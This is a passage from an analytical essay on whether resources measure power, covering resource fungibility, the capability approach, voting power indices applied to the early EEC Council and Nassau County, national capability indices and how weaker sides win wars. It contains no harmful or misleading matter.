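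A vote is less convertible than money, though it is easier to count. A legislator can promise to support a colleague's bill in return for support on her own, but she can't lawfully sell her vote, save it for next year or use it in another assembly. Even within her assembly, a party's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. A warship can escort merchant ships, blockade a port or evacuate civilians, but it is little help in getting another government to change its interest rates.

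These differences affect how an agent should prepare for trouble. Someone who saves money is ready for small, medium and large financial problems, because the same savings can pay a chemist or a bank. Political resources don't accumulate like this. In one of Baldwin's examples, a country that stores enough food for a seven-year famine may find it harder to refuse poor countries that ask for food aid. He concluded that preparing for the worst case is often imprudent, because it can leave a country less able to deal with milder, more likely problems.

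Fungibility is a matter of degree. Baldwin expected money, time, information and a reputation for carrying out threats and promises to be useful in most situations, though he thought no political resource was nearly as fungible as money. Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, considered military force more fungible than Baldwin did. Art held that resources become more fungible as an agent acquires more of them, so power is more fungible for strong states than for weak ones.

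Baldwin replied that this confuses how many things an agent can do with how versatile each resource is. He accepted that states with more resources can influence more actors and more issues. But rich people can also buy more things than poor people, and that doesn't make a rich person's dollar more fungible. This is correct about dollars, but it is less clear that it answers Art's point, because some uses of force require a minimum amount. A large navy can blockade a long coastline while escorting convoys elsewhere, but two frigates can't manage even the blockade. As Baldwin would insist, no single ship is more versatile because it belongs to the larger navy, but the navy as a whole can do kinds of things that the two frigates can't.

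A second argument for the wide usefulness of force is that other forms of power depend on it. Truthout's *Has Economic Power Replaced Military Might* compares the security that armed force provides to oxygen, which people notice only when it becomes scarce. Markets need political order, which rests partly on coercion. A state that protects its allies may also be able to ask them for trade concessions.

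The comparison with oxygen doesn't show that more armed force brings more power, however. Runners need oxygen to race, but it doesn't decide which of them wins. Trade may likewise need some armed protection without the best-armed state getting the best terms. Baldwin doubted that American threats of force in 1973 had worked better than the Arab oil embargo. He also suspected that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had caused resentment that made Eastern Europe harder to dominate, though he admitted that the opposite might be true.

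Art also pointed out that political leaders can, at least sometimes, form a rough idea of one another's capabilities. If practitioners can compare armies with economies, theorists who call the comparison impossible seem to be demanding too much precision. Guzzini accepts the observation but thinks it changes the theory. Leaders have to agree on some stand-in for power before they can bargain over it, and in his view this agreement helps give the resources their value. A large navy may then bring influence in trade talks because other governments treat its owner as a great power, much as a banknote buys bread because shopkeepers accept it. Such influence can be considerable, but it would shrink if those governments came to think something else mattered more.

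When evidence is thin, much depends on where the burden of proof lies. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were sceptical about fungibility, but they started by assuming it and looked for exceptions. Baldwin recommended assuming that each resource works only in particular situations, then relaxing that assumption as evidence of wider use came in, because he could find many studies that exaggerated how widely power resources could be used and hardly any that overstated the importance of context.

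### The same income in different hands

Even money, which can buy almost anything, can do more for one person than for another. The economist Amartya Sen made this point central to *Equality of What?*, his 1979 lecture on what a just society should try to equalise. He considered a disabled person who gets less out of a given income than others do. If two people each have $2,000 a month, but one has to spend $500 of it on a wheelchair, taxis and help at home, that person has only $1,500 left to do what the other can do with $2,000.

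Sen used the case against two theories. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of satisfaction, would give the disabled person less money than other people if each extra dollar brought that person less satisfaction. John Rawls's theory of justice compares people by their "primary goods", which include rights, opportunities and income, and on this measure the disabled person has no claim to anything extra. Sen saw an element of fetishism in Rawls's approach, because it treats goods as advantage when advantage is a relation between people and goods. He proposed comparing people by what they are able to do, such as move about, feed themselves adequately and take part in community life.

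His subject was justice, not power over other people. But the ability to get across town is a power in the broad sense, and income is one of the resources behind it, so his objection to Rawls is close to the charge of confusing power with resources. The case is also simpler than Baldwin's, because the disabled person has no opponent to defeat and nobody to persuade, and may be extremely good at managing money.

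Sen, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and others developed this idea into the capability approach. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) explains its basic distinction by comparing fasting with starving. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but the person who fasts could eat. A functioning is what a person actually does or is, and a capability is what they could do or be. The approach therefore separates an ability from its exercise, as Kenny did.

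Ratti and Graves follow the economist and philosopher Ingrid Robeyns in listing three kinds of conversion factor, which help or hinder people in turning what they have into what they can do. Personal factors include metabolism, physical condition and the ability to read. Social factors include gender roles and discrimination, and environmental factors include climate and location. A bicycle greatly extends what its owner can do in the Netherlands, where cycle paths are almost everywhere, but it does little for someone in a desert, someone who can't pedal, or a woman whose neighbours would not tolerate her riding one. The second term in the schema therefore has to cover an agent's body as well as its skill.

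Economists have tried to estimate how much extra income disability requires. They compare households with the same income, measure how much lower the standard of living is in those with a disabled member, and calculate how much more income would close the gap. The same calculation gave group E a target of nearly $21,000. *The Extra Costs Associated with Living with a Disability in the United States* (Goodman et al., 2020) estimated that a household containing an adult whose disability limits their ability to work needs on average 28 per cent more income to live as well as a comparable household without one. For a household on the median income, this came to $17,690 a year.

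Such a correction would make a ranking of households by income more accurate, and that might satisfy someone who, like Dowding, favours measuring power by resources. But an average hides large differences between mild and severe impairments, and the result depends on what the researchers count as a good standard of living. There are also obstacles that no single household could pay to remove. A wheelchair user with an extra $17,690 still can't reach a railway platform that has only stairs, but she could if the railway company installed a lift, even if her income stayed the same.

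## When does a count of votes misstate voting power?

The gap between an agent's resources and its power is usually hard to measure. Voting is an exception, because an assembly's rules specify exactly how votes turn into decisions, and casting a vote takes no skill. The schema of resources, skill and circumstances therefore reduces to the votes on each side and the rule for counting them. One can then calculate how much power a given number of votes confers, under certain assumptions about how the other members vote.

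### Critical voters

Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, considered a body of three voters, A, B and C, who hold 50, 49 and 1 votes. A motion needs a simple majority of 51. A can pass a motion with either B or C, but B and C can't pass one without A. C therefore has as much voting power with 1 vote as B has with 49.

Game theorists call such a body a weighted voting game. It has a set of voters, a weight for each voter (the number of votes that voter casts), and a quota (the total weight a motion needs to pass). They write Riker's example as [51; 50, 49, 1], with the quota first. A coalition is any group of voters who support a motion, and it wins if their weights add up to at least the quota. A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without that member.

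The Banzhaf index takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf. If ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions in which voter i is critical, the voter's index is

βᵢ = ηᵢ ÷ (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

Riker's body has three winning coalitions: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical in all of them, B only in the first, and C only in the second. The index is therefore 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

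The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in 1954. They imagined the voters joining a coalition one at a time, and calculated the proportion of all possible orders in which a given voter's arrival brings the total up to the quota. Their index gives A 2/3, and B and C 1/6 each. According to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), the Banzhaf index measures a voter's influence over whether bills pass, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Influence is usually the better model of a legislature, since a law against polluting rivers also affects those who voted against it.

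### The Council of 1958

The European Economic Community began in 1958 with six member states, whose governments voted in a Council of Ministers. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass when the treaty called for weighted voting. This voting game is written [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

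Six governments can divide into supporters and opponents in 64 ways, and the supporters win in 14 of them. The 14 winning coalitions form seven pairs, because Luxembourg can join or stay out of each without changing the result:

| Coalition | Votes without Luxembourg | Votes with Luxembourg | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 12 | 13 | Germany, France, Italy |
| Germany, France, Italy, Belgium | 14 | 15 | Germany, France, Italy |
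| Germany, France, Italy, Netherlands | 14 | 15 | Germany, France, Italy |
| Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 16 | 17 | none |
| Germany, France, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | 13 | all four |
| Germany, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | 13 | all four |
| France, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | 13 | all four |

Each row stands for two coalitions. Germany is critical in five rows, so it has 10 critical positions, and Belgium is critical in three, so it has six. There are 42 critical positions altogether.

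| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Critical positions | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| France | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Italy | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Netherlands | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A count of votes almost exactly matches the power of the three large members, understates that of Belgium and the Netherlands, and overstates that of Luxembourg, which had none. A motion needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's single vote could decide the outcome only if the other supporters had exactly 11. That was impossible because every other member had an even number of votes.

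Suppose the treaty had set the quota at 13. Luxembourg would then have been critical whenever the other supporters had exactly 12 votes, and the six members' counts of critical positions would have been 8, 8, 8, 4, 4 and 4. Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium with half as many votes. Each member has the same number of votes under both quotas, so the votes alone can't explain the difference in power.

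Until 1972, Luxembourg was powerless under only one of the Council's voting rules, although textbooks often call it powerless in general. Where the treaty required no Commission proposal, the 12 votes needed to pass a motion had to come from at least four members. Germany, France and Italy then needed a fourth government, which could be Luxembourg, and this gave it one critical position out of 42. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* adds that every member had a veto during a transitional period that ended in 1965, and an informal veto over matters of vital national interest after a compromise in 1966. When a motion needs everyone's agreement, each member is critical only in the coalition of all six, so Luxembourg has the same voting power as Germany.

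A member can also gain power while its share of the votes falls. When Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973, the revised weights in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community* gave Luxembourg 2 votes out of 58, with a quota of 41. Its share fell from 5.9% to 3.4%. But the four largest members now had 40 votes, one short of the quota, and Luxembourg could make up the difference. Its vote was decisive in 5 of the 256 ways the other eight governments could divide, which is a small number but more than before.

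### Banzhaf and Nassau County

Banzhaf published his index in 1965, in an article titled "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". One of his targets was the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, in the suburbs of New York City. In the usual account, the two supervisors from the town of Hempstead had 31 votes each, Oyster Bay's had 28, North Hempstead's had 21, and Long Beach's and Glen Cove's had 2 each. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes to pass.

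Any two of the three supervisors with the most votes could pass a motion, since even the smallest such pair had 31 + 28 = 59 votes. If only one of the three was in favour, the supporters had at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56 votes, which was too few. The top three therefore had a third of the power each, and the others had none, even though North Hempstead's supervisor had 18% of the votes.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, adopted Banzhaf's standard in 1967, in a case about another county. According to a later federal decision, *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (E.D.N.Y. 1993), the Court of Appeals gave the example of a legislator who represents 60% of the people and casts 60% of the votes, but has all the power when a simple majority decides. It required counties that used weighted voting to justify it with computer analyses, and worried that such cases would draw courts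 into a "mathematical quagmire".

In 1970 the same court struck down Nassau's own system in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, because Hempstead had 57% of the county's population but the county charter forbade any town to cast more than half the votes. This was not Banzhaf's objection. The cap also casts doubt on the usual account, in which Hempstead's two supervisors have 31 votes each, or 54% of the total. The court put Hempstead's share at 49.6%, a figure the Second Circuit quoted in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1984). With that share, Hempstead's two supervisors would have needed one ally, and even Glen Cove's supervisor would have been enough. Banzhaf's arithmetic is correct for the textbook weights, but the three smallest members may not have been powerless in practice.

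The county then began to choose its weights by computer, so that each municipality's share of voting power would approximate its share of the population. The first such plan gave Hempstead 70 votes out of 130 and set the majority at 71. A trial judge called it "a strained attempt to keep the old unconstitutional apportionment", but the Court of Appeals upheld it in 1973. The plan of 1982 had 108 votes and a quota of 65:

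| Municipality | Share of population | Votes | Share of votes | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 55.9% | 30 + 28 | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Oyster Bay | 23.1% | 22 | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 15 | 13.9% | 17.3% |
| Long Beach | 2.6% | 7 | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Glen Cove | 1.9% | 6 | 5.6% | 1.9% |

Glen Cove's share of the power almost exactly matched its share of the population, though its share of the votes was three times as large. Long Beach had only one more vote than Glen Cove but was critical to the outcome three times as often.

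Federal judges let the 1982 plan stand. In 1989, however, the US Supreme Court declined to use the Banzhaf index to judge New York City's Board of Estimate, because it considered the index theoretical and unrealistic. The district court in the Jackson case later found that Nassau's weighted voting violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to a later opinion on the legal site Leagle, the county changed its system in 1994.

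### When votes are a good guide

The worry is much older than the index. Felsenthal and Machover credit Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, with exposing the fallacy of equating voting power with weight. Martin feared that the large states would vote as blocs in the House of Representatives and have more than their fair share of power. He was right that power need not be proportional to votes, but it would have been almost exactly proportional for the 13 state delegations, which had between 1 and 10 seats each.

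In 1952 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose outlined a result that helps to explain why. If a motion needs half the total weight to pass, and there are many voters, none with a large share, the ratio between two voters' power tends towards the ratio between their votes. Penrose's proof was faulty, but Felsenthal and Machover say that the result holds in a wide range of cases. A count of votes is therefore most likely to mislead in a small body with a few large blocs, like the Council or the county board.

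Even there, one can calculate the index from the rules and everyone's votes alone. This helps the case for measuring power by resources, but only if resources are measured relationally rather than separately for each agent, since one can't tell what Luxembourg's vote was worth without knowing the quota and the other five weights.

Shares of power, however, don't show how easily an assembly can act, because they always add up to 100%, even if it can hardly pass anything. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman separated three quantities: an assembly's power to act, a member's power to prevent action, and a member's power to initiate it. The power to act is the proportion of coalitions that win, which was 14 out of 64, or 22%, in the 1958 Council. Germany had much more power to prevent action than to initiate it, because by changing its vote it could have defeated 10 of the 14 winning coalitions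 but rescued only 10 of the 50 losing ones.

A reform can make it far easier for the Council of the European Union to pass laws while barely changing its members' shares of voting power. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) reports that new quotas could raise the proportion of winning coalitions in today's Council from 13.2% to 20.8%, while changing each member's Shapley–Shubik index by less than 3.5% of its value.

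### Alliances and preferences

The Banzhaf index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin, but members of an alliance don't vote that way. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could have settled their position by majority vote among themselves and then cast their five votes together. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* calculates that Luxembourg would then have been critical in 18.75% of cases, up from zero, because its vote could decide what the bloc did. Belgium and the Netherlands would each have been critical in 18.75% of cases too, the same as without the alliance.

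An alliance can also take power away from outsiders. If Hempstead's two supervisors had always voted together under the 1982 plan, they would have had 58 votes. Glen Cove's 6 would have brought them to 64, one short of the quota, and no other combination would have made Glen Cove critical either. The plan closely matched Glen Cove's power to its population only on the assumption that Hempstead's two supervisors voted independently.

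*Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999) objects more generally that the indices either ignore what governments want or take account of it in ways that give unstable results. It also argues that no index can capture the power to set the agenda. The Commission, for example, had no vote in the Council, but the Council could amend a Commission proposal only by unanimous vote. If five of the six governments wanted a change and the sixth disagreed, the five had to accept or reject the proposal as it stood.

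Braham and Holler (2005) reply in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that power is a generic ability to affect outcomes, so a measure of it should not depend on preferences. They locate power in the game form, a description of a game that specifies what each player can do and which outcomes follow, but not what the players want.

Their reply also guards against mistaking success for power. Penrose showed that if everyone votes at random, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half the proportion of cases in which that voter is critical. In the 1958 Council, this gives Germany about 66% and Luxembourg 50%. Luxembourg would have got its way half the time without ever affecting a result. If it had happened to agree with the three large members on everything, it would have got its way more often without gaining any power.

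Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, answer that preferences help determine both which outcomes are possible and which occur. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, likewise defend an index that includes preferences and strategic calculation as well as the voting rules.

Braham and Holler argue persuasively that an agent's power doesn't depend on its own preferences, since being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. But other people's preferences are more like the conditions an agent faces. Suppose two large parties in a parliament have 45 seats each and a small one has 10. Any two can form a majority, so the index gives each party a third of the power. If the large parties refuse to work together, neither can govern without the small party, which can then demand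 a great deal from whichever it supports. The small party's seats, the rules and its general ability to turn a minority into a majority are unchanged, but it can obtain more this year.

People who draft a constitution can't know what parties will want in thirty years, so they have good reason to ignore preferences when measuring voting power. A minister counting likely votes the day before a vote doesn't have that reason. In 1968, Banzhaf himself distinguished the power inherent in a voting rule from the power that members actually have.

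## Do military and economic totals predict who prevails?

No fixed rule turns soldiers and steel into victories the way voting rules turn votes into an assembly's decisions. Political scientists can still check how often the side with more resources wins, using annual figures on states' resources since 1816 and records of how disputes between states ended. In very unequal wars since 1800, the side with more people and soldiers has won about seven times in ten. Across international disputes of every size, the standard comparison of two states' resources predicts the outcome hardly better than guessing.

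### An index of national capability

The usual measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which comes from Correlates of War, a long-running academic project that collects statistics on war. The latest edition, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022 and uses six figures for each state in each year: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure. To find a state's score, one works out its share of the world total for each component and averages the six shares:

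CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) ÷ 6

A state with 20% of the world's soldiers and 8% of everything else measured would score 0.10, and one with all the world's people, steel, energy and armed forces would score 1. The highest score in the data is that of the United States in 1945, according to the documentation for *cow_nmc* in the software package peacesciencer.

In the edition of the data that ends in 2007, China's score for that year is about 0.199 and that of the United States is about 0.142. Three of the six components are counts of inhabitants, city dwellers and soldiers, and China also made more than a third of the world's steel. The United States spent several times as much on its armed forces, but spending is only one component. Anyone who read the index as a ranking of power would have concluded that China was already well ahead, when it had no aircraft carrier in service and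 could do little fighting far from its coast.

A large error in one component can distort the whole score. An early edition listed 15.2 million military personnel for Russia in 2000, when the correct figure was 1.004 million. Fixing the typo lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

Even accurate figures can mislead. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, points out that military spending rises with cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement, none of which helps an army fight, and that a year's budget leaves out weapons bought earlier. Kitchen also considers the choice and weighting of components in such totals essentially arbitrary. Scholars built these totals to study broad patterns in great-power rivalry, and Kitchen considers it a category mistake to use them to measure what a state can make others do.

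### Predicting the outcome of a dispute

To compare two states, researchers usually divide one state's score by the sum of both scores. This capability ratio was 0.58 for China against the United States in 2007. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the ratio on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They range from the seizure of a fishing boat to a world war. The ratio predicted how these disputes ended barely better than random guessing.

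Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a different score from the same data. *The Balance of Power and War* explains that they used each component of CINC as a separate predictor of victory in an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are combined. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score expresses power as a probability, and it predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio did.

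Such a large improvement is possible because averaging discards information. CINC gives one per cent of the world's steel the same weight as one per cent of its soldiers, whether the year is 1850 or 2000 and whoever the opponent is. Models given the components separately can weight them unequally and let the value of one depend on another. For example, the value of an extra hundred thousand soldiers may depend heavily on whether the state can arm them.

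Carroll and Kenkel also repeated earlier studies using DOE scores. Reed and colleagues (2008) had examined how the risk of conflict depends on the match between states' power and the benefits they enjoy. With the new scores, the risk was always highest when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power, contrary to the original conclusions. In 18 other studies that had controlled for power, replacing the standard measure usually improved the model's fit, both to the data used to fit it and to held-out data.

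These results are strong evidence against CINC but much weaker evidence against using resources to predict who prevails, since the better score is built largely from resource data. They also don't separate the effect of resources from that of skill. Industrial states have often had better-trained officers as well as more steel, so steel may predict victory partly because skill tends to accompany it. A score ten times better than the capability ratio may also still be poor. If the ratio removed 1% of the error in a guess, the score would remove only 10%.

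Disputes are also a biased sample of rivalries, because a weak state that expects to lose will often give way before anybody makes a threat. In a hypothetical hundred rivalries between a stronger and a weaker state, suppose the weaker state concedes at once in 80. The other 20 become disputes because both sides think they might win, and the stronger side prevails in 11 of them. A researcher who looked only at the disputes would find that the stronger side won 55% of the time, although it got its way in 91 of the hundred rivalries. Resources can therefore matter a good deal even if they poorly predict who wins disputes, because they can lead weaker states to concede before a dispute starts.

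### How often the weak win

Wars between very unequal opponents should be the easiest to predict. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied 197 of them from 1800 to 1998. To measure a side's material power, he multiplied its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side's halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. A side could meet this threshold with only about 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy, because 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10, and half of that is 5.

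The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars. Arreguin-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, extended the count to 2003 and put the stronger side's success at 71.5%. By half-century, it fell steadily:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

In the 2001 article, at least, a stalemate or an unfinished war counts as a loss for the stronger side. The Korean War is one example. So the last row doesn't mean that the weak now defeat the strong in half of their wars.

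The sample may also overstate the advantage of strength, because states with large armies can often choose whom to attack. Arreguín-Toft treats the stronger side as the attacker throughout, though he acknowledges exceptions. Only eleven of his cases come from another scholar's list of wars started by the weaker side. If strong states mostly attack where they expect to win, their record of seven victories in ten is less impressive than it looks.

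Arreguín-Toft himself explains who wins by the strategies the two sides use. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, by attacking its armed forces or defending against them in the open. An indirect approach aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weak do this through guerrilla warfare, and the strong through what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or putting them in concentration camps. He predicted that the strong would win if both sides used the same approach, because nothing would offset their advantage. If the approaches differed, the war would drag on until the stronger side's public or ruling elite lost patience.

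The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which they took opposite approaches. The opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69. The difference in outcomes is large and statistically significant, but the appendix lists only 22 opposite-approach wars, of which the weaker side won 14.

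Some of the coding is questionable. A bombing campaign counts as barbarism if the attacker accepts civilian deaths after its own assessments have cast considerable doubt on whether the bombing works. The definition therefore partly builds in the failure that the theory predicts for such campaigns against a direct defence. The American war in Vietnam is classified as an opposite-approach war in the text but as a same-approach war in the appendix. Reclassifying that one war would barely change the percentages, but the appendix also lists France's defeat in Algeria and the Soviet Union's in Afghanistan as same-approach wars, which the strong side should have won according to the theory.

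Strategy explains less of the long decline in strong actors' success than Arreguín-Toft suggests. Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of the total in the first half-century to 22.2% in the last. By the article's figures, the strong win 37% of these wars and 76% of the others. A 16-point rise in the share of such wars, multiplied by that 39-point gap, should have lowered the strong side's overall success rate by about 6 points, but it fell by almost 40. The rest of the decline must have other causes, and the book considers two, the spread of nationalism and of modern small arms. The same ratio of forces that predicted the winner well in 1840 may therefore predict it poorly today.

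### Were the winners really weak?

By Arreguín-Toft's measure, China was the stronger side in the Second Opium War, which it lost to Britain and France, and again in its war with Japan in 1894–95. China had many more people than its enemies, but few historians would call Victorian Britain the weaker side. Apparent upsets like these may result from how strength was measured.

The political scientist Michael Beckley generalized this complaint in *The Power of Nations* (2018). Totals such as GDP or CINC include what people produce without subtracting the resources used to feed, police and protect them, so they exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, calls the argument for net indicators over gross ones an important contribution to the measurement of state power.

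Beckley's index, as ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* describes it in a discussion of his book, multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head. With Y for GDP and P for population:

index = Y × (Y ÷ P) = Y² ÷ P

If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous one gets a quarter of the other's score. Beckley tested the idea on rivalries between great powers, including China's with Britain and Japan, and on larger sets of disputes and wars. He found that the net measure accounted for outcomes better than the gross ones.

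The index doesn't literally subtract anything, however. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed a measure in 2020 that does. Their surplus domestic product is GDP minus what it would cost to keep the population alive at bare subsistence. Suppose subsistence costs $1,000 a year for each person, and compare two imaginary countries:

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 billion | 50 million |
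| GDP | $1.2 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| Surplus domestic product | $0.2 trillion | $0.55 trillion |
| Beckley's index (X = 1) | 1 | 5 |

X has twice Y's GDP, but Y scores higher on both net measures. The two measures diverge when both countries are rich. If two countries each have a GDP of $20 trillion, one with 1.4 billion people and the other with 350 million, their surpluses are almost equal, at $18.6 trillion and $19.65 trillion. Beckley's index still gives the smaller country four times the score. So measuring power "net of costs" doesn't settle how to rank today's largest economies, because the ranking depends on which costs one counts.

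Beckley's index squares GDP, which also magnifies any errors in it. Kitchen mentions that when Nigeria revised its method of calculating GDP in 2014, its measured GDP rose 89% overnight. Nobody thought the country had become almost twice as powerful, but its score on Beckley's index would have risen by a factor of 1.89², or more than three and a half.

Beckley's better results support allowing for costs when counting resources, but his index also uses GDP per head as a proxy for military efficiency, on the assumption that richer countries field more capable forces for their size. If the index predicts well, that may be partly because it indirectly measures skill.

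### How armies use what they have

Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of warfare, studied that skill in *Military Power* (2004). He calls the way an army uses its troops and weapons force employment. He argues that since about 1917, firepower has been so lethal that soldiers who move in the open in large groups die quickly, however many there are. Armies that survive use what he calls the modern system. Their troops disperse, move from cover to cover in small units, and fire on enemy soldiers to keep them under cover while others advance. Defenders arrange themselves in depth and keep reserves behind the line.

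Biddle chose battles in which numbers and methods predicted different outcomes. In March 1918 the Germans attacked the British on the Somme with a modest advantage in numbers. They used the new methods against a shallow defence and broke through, after years in which much greater efforts had failed. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen, in Operation Goodwood, with far more tanks than the Germans and the support of heavy bombers. The Germans had prepared a deep defence, and the British gained a few miles and lost several hundred tanks. Someone comparing only tanks and guns would have expected Goodwood to be the more successful offensive.

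He also used a computer simulation of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War, in which American troops destroyed a large Iraqi force with very few losses. American losses rose sharply in versions where the Iraqis avoided the mistakes they had made in the real battle, such as failing to post sentries far enough forward or to dig in their tanks properly. The Americans' equipment was therefore so effective partly because their opponents were unskilled.

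Traditional methods of predicting battles depend more on numbers. One rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through. In the best-known form of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester's equations, fighting strength grows with the square of numbers, so an army outnumbered two to one would need soldiers four times as effective to fight to a draw. According to the Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies historical combat data, Biddle considers neither idea empirically proven, but he concedes that predictions based on force employment have a poor record.

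That concession weakens the case for using skill to forecast who will win more than the case for using it to explain who won. An observer can count tanks by satellite in peacetime, but may not learn whether the crews can use cover under fire until they are in combat.

The Six-Day War of 1967 shows that military and economic totals can fail to predict the winner. Israel had a smaller population and smaller armed forces than its opponents. It destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground on the first morning and won a conventional war in less than a week. Arreguín-Toft's theory predicts that the weaker side will lose when both sides fight conventionally. Surprise and superior training explain Israel's victory better.

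### Vietnam

Lukes cited Vietnam and postwar Iraq as evidence against equating power with armed force. The two cases also show how hard it can be to tell which link between resources and outcome failed.

In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The American advantage was roughly tenfold in both. Arreguín-Toft, counting allies, puts the ratio at 53 to 1, which looks much larger because he multiplies the population and troop advantages together.

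American forces regularly destroyed the enemy's main units in pitched battles, and North Vietnam responded by putting more of its effort into the guerrilla war. Heavy reliance on artillery and air strikes against the guerrillas killed civilians and turned villagers against the side that was supposed to be protecting them. Bombing the North from 1965 to 1968 did not change its war aims, and Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, reported that the destroyed targets had no military value. Kitchen notes that officials in McNamara's department had meanwhile been treating enemy body counts as a key measure of progress.

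The United States failed mainly because it could not convert one kind of power into another. Its army, trained and equipped to fight in Europe, could destroy regiments but could not create a government that the South Vietnamese would support. Lack of skill contributed less. The Marines had some success when they stationed small units in villages alongside local militia, but the method was slow, and time favoured the other side. Circumstances mattered too, since Washington limited the war for fear of bringing in China, and corrupt officials in the South embezzled supplies meant for resettled villagers.

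Kitchen uses the same war to make the opposite point from Lukes. He says few people would conclude from the result that the United States had been less powerful than North Vietnam, because failing to do something doesn't prove that one lacked the power to do it. Both uses are legitimate, provided one says which outcome is meant. The United States plainly had the power to destroy North Vietnamese divisions, but it is much less clear that it had the power to preserve a non-communist South Vietnam, and the fact that its army was larger doesn't show whether it did.

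The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because they have less at stake and so give up first. If that happened in Vietnam, the American defeat looks like unwillingness rather than inability. But by the early 1970s the voters' unwillingness to support the war had left the government unable to go on fighting it. A judgment about American power in Vietnam therefore depends partly on whether it concerns the voters or the government.

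### Iraq and Ukraine

In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq and took Baghdad in about three weeks. Its resources were as useful for overthrowing the government as their size suggested, but much less useful for keeping order afterwards. Tanks and aircraft were no help in telling insurgents from their neighbours, and the coalition had too few soldiers to guard a country of some 25 million people.

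Skill played a larger part in Iraq than in Vietnam. The occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003, which put several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. In 2007 the United States sent about 30,000 extra troops, moved soldiers out of large bases to protect civilians, and worked with Sunni tribes that had turned against al-Qaeda. Violence then fell far more than one would expect from the modest increase in troops. Scholars still disagree about how much of the fall was due to the new methods and how much to the tribes switching sides, which the Americans encouraged but did not start.

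Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 initially failed for different reasons. Russia had about three and a half times Ukraine's population, some 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 200,000, and an economy roughly nine times as large. By Arreguín-Toft's method, the ratio was about 8 to 1, well above his threshold. Russian columns ran short of fuel and supplies on the roads to Kyiv, which many Western officials had expected to fall within days. By early April, Russian forces had withdrawn from all of northern Ukraine.

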